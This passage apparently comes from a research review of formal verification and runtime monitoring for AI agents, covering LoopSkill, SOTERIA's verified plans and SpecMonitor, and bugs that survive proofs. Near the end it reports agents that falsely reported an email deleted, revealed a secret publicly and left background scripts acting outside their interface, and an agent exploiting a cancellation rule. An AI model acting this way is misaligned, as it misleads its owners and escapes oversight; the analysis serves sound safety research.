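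| Linking a report to its patch | 8 | The report used the wrong kind of reference to the patch |
| Sending and recovering messages | 3 | No clear confirmation arrived before the permitted repairs ran out |
| Start-up and policy | 2 | An agent accessed a forbidden file path |

They attribute this to the protocol leaving too much clerical work to the models. A model had to copy long identifiers, choose between several digests (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) and fill in exact field names. One mistake was enough for the Gateway to reject a report on a good patch. They propose keeping the checks but having ordinary code fill in every value it can compute. This fits the theory well, because a value that the scaffold computes is no longer a model answer. The proof doesn't need havoc for it, and the model can't get it wrong.

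The result is unlikely to be bad luck alone. If the runs were independent, a protocol that finalised 15% of such runs would finalise none of 19 less than 5% of the time. But the study's design doesn't support much more than that. The experimenters cut the planned 140 runs to 60 after seeing interim results, so they call the study exploratory. It covers one version of the protocol on one computer set-up with a 30-minute limit, although LoopSkill is meant for long projects with interruptions. The experimenters also devised the failure categories after seeing the failures.

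The comparison of patches is weaker still. Of the 18 tasks with valid scores for both, the agent with a reviewer succeeded on four where LoopSkill failed, and the reverse never happened. With so few differences, an exact test gives $p = 0.125$.

The experiment also does not measure how safe the protocol is. Nobody counted how many invalid reports reached the Gateway or how many it wrongly accepted. No run was finalised, so a false finalisation could not have been observed, and a Gateway that rejected everything would have produced the same result.

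### Checking follow-up actions before execution

LoopSkill rejects a bad step after the model has proposed it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the agent does anything. A language model writes a plan as a graph of steps and conditions, and Dafny checks that every path obeys the rules, every tool call meets its precondition and the plan can't get stuck. If the check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to eight times. During the run, a second component called the SpecMonitor checks each tool call and blocks any that would break a rule.

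Planning ahead matters when one action requires another later, such as reading a file back after writing it. Agent-C has to allow the write and can only end the run in an error state if the read never happens. Dafny can reject a plan before it runs if some path writes the file and ends without reading it back.

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four models on 50 airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench and on 43 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon. The selected Toolathlon tasks involve files, documents and a command line. In the table, "unguarded" agents had the rules in their prompt, but nothing enforced them. Agents using SOTERIA committed no violations, so the table gives a single completion rate for them.

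| Tasks and model | Completed, unguarded | Completed without a violation, unguarded | Completed, SOTERIA | Violations, unguarded | Cost per task, unguarded → SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% | 29 | $0.031 → $0.125 |
| Airline, Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% | 25 | $0.020 → $0.134 |
| Airline, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 28 | $0.076 → $0.132 |
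| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | 11 | $0.318 → $0.796 |
| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% | 42 | $0.045 → $0.033 |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 2.3% | 16.3% | 32 | $0.212 → $0.037 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% | 33 | $0.341 → $0.083 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | 34 | $0.972 → $0.431 |

On the airline tasks, SOTERIA improved completion for every model but cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much, because it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, it needs only one plan per task and was cheaper.

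He and colleagues conclude that agents need not trade usefulness for safety. Their Toolathlon figures for the two Claude models don't quite support this. Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks unguarded and only 8 with SOTERIA. SOTERIA comes out ahead only because the main measure doesn't count tasks completed with a rule violation. That is reasonable if every rule matters, but a user who cares mostly about the finished document would be worse off with SOTERIA.

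SOTERIA's advantage over other guards may also be smaller than it appears in the single runs. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, SOTERIA completed 60% and AgentSpec, which only monitors calls, completed 50% without a violation. Over five runs, with at most three planning retries instead of eight, the averages were 50.8% and 48.0%, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

The SpecMonitor is the main reason there were no violations. With verified plans but no monitor, the agents still committed 12 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini 3 Flash, because the model carrying out the plan could depart from it. If the monitor works correctly, it guarantees that an agent using any model will obey rules that forbid a call. It has the same limit as Agent-C on follow-up duties, so the lack of violations there was observed with four models but isn't guaranteed for others.

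All of this depends on how He and colleagues formalised the rules, which they corrected and extended while auditing the results. In one unguarded run, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The run received full credit on the benchmark. SOTERIA would have required a check that no flight had been flown, which the agent skipped. But SOTERIA's cancellation rule accepts any reservation whose cabin was "business" at an earlier lookup, so an agent that upgraded the reservation and looked it up again before cancelling would apparently pass.

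### Where bugs remain after a proof

Formal verification of agents is too new for anyone to have collected its failures systematically. The closest evidence comes from older work on distributed systems. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

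According to the paper, quoted by Faria (2017) in a mailing-list post of the same name, the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to its surroundings. The researchers found none in the verified protocols, despite looking for more than eight months. MIT's lecture notes on the paper, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, add that a specification can guarantee too little, for example by leaving open whether the system may carry out the same request twice. A payment agent built to such a specification could pay an invoice twice.

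Later work on other kinds of software found much the same pattern. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of programs. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), none of the problems found in CompCert were in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. The same study reports that CompCert has still had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers.

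*Verifying Verified Code* (2021) examined a C library from Amazon Web Services that had already been verified, and found errors in the specifications. Some postconditions were unreachable, so the verifier never tested them. The developers had relied on code review and on measuring how much of the code the checks exercised, and some of these errors had survived for years. They were exposed by a vacuity test similar to those that PocketFlow's specifications had to pass.

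A proof about a design can also miss errors in the program that implements it. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes a distributed system whose developers checked its formal specification mainly by model checking and simulation. Checking the specification could not reveal some bugs in the implementation, and it also turned up safety violations that the implementation did not share. The developers found that the most efficient way to make the two agree was *trace validation*, which checks whether the specification allows recorded runs of the real program.

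The same technique would suit a verified scaffold. Every recorded run with a real model should also be a possible run of the program with havoc. If one isn't, the verifier's description of the model call is too narrow, perhaps because the service returned an error that the declared type doesn't include. But a successful check proves nothing about other runs, and it can't detect an effect that wasn't recorded.

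In an agent, the places to look for bugs are therefore the parser, the code connecting the verified core to its tools, the declarations of external methods and the wording of the policy. The four studies are not a random sample of verified software, so they can't be used to estimate how many bugs to expect in these places.

### Effects that the interface did not show

An agent's connecting code can have much farther-reaching effects than a compiler's. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, several effects spread beyond the conversation where they began, two of which involved real outside services.

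In one case, a researcher asked an agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so after the researcher approved a drastic alternative, it reset its own mail set-up and reported the secret deleted. The agent's owner could still read the message on the mail provider's website. The false assumption was that the agent's machine held all the data that mattered, and a check of that machine alone would have confirmed the report.

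The next day, the owner asked the agent to summarise what had happened and post about it. The agent published a long account on Moltbook, a public social platform for AI agents, and again revealed that a secret existed. People outside the laboratory then told the researchers that another agent had put their agent on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The assumption that an agent on an isolated virtual machine affects only that machine would be false here. The isolation protected the researchers' computers, but the agent had internet access, and the researchers had intended it to use outside services.

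The background scripts violate a third assumption, that a tool call has no further effects once it returns. The command that started the scripts passed through the agent's interface, but their later actions bypassed it. For effect exclusivity to hold, either the proof would have to model everything such a script might do, or the sandbox would have to end every process that a call leaves running.

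The agents could also rewrite the files containing their own operating instructions and memory, so the problem of the changeable settings file described earlier applied to them from the start.

Nobody had formally verified these scaffolds. The researchers had also removed tool restrictions and departed from OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. The incidents are therefore evidence about the assumption that a virtual machine contains an agent's effects, and they don't contradict any theorem about a scaffold.
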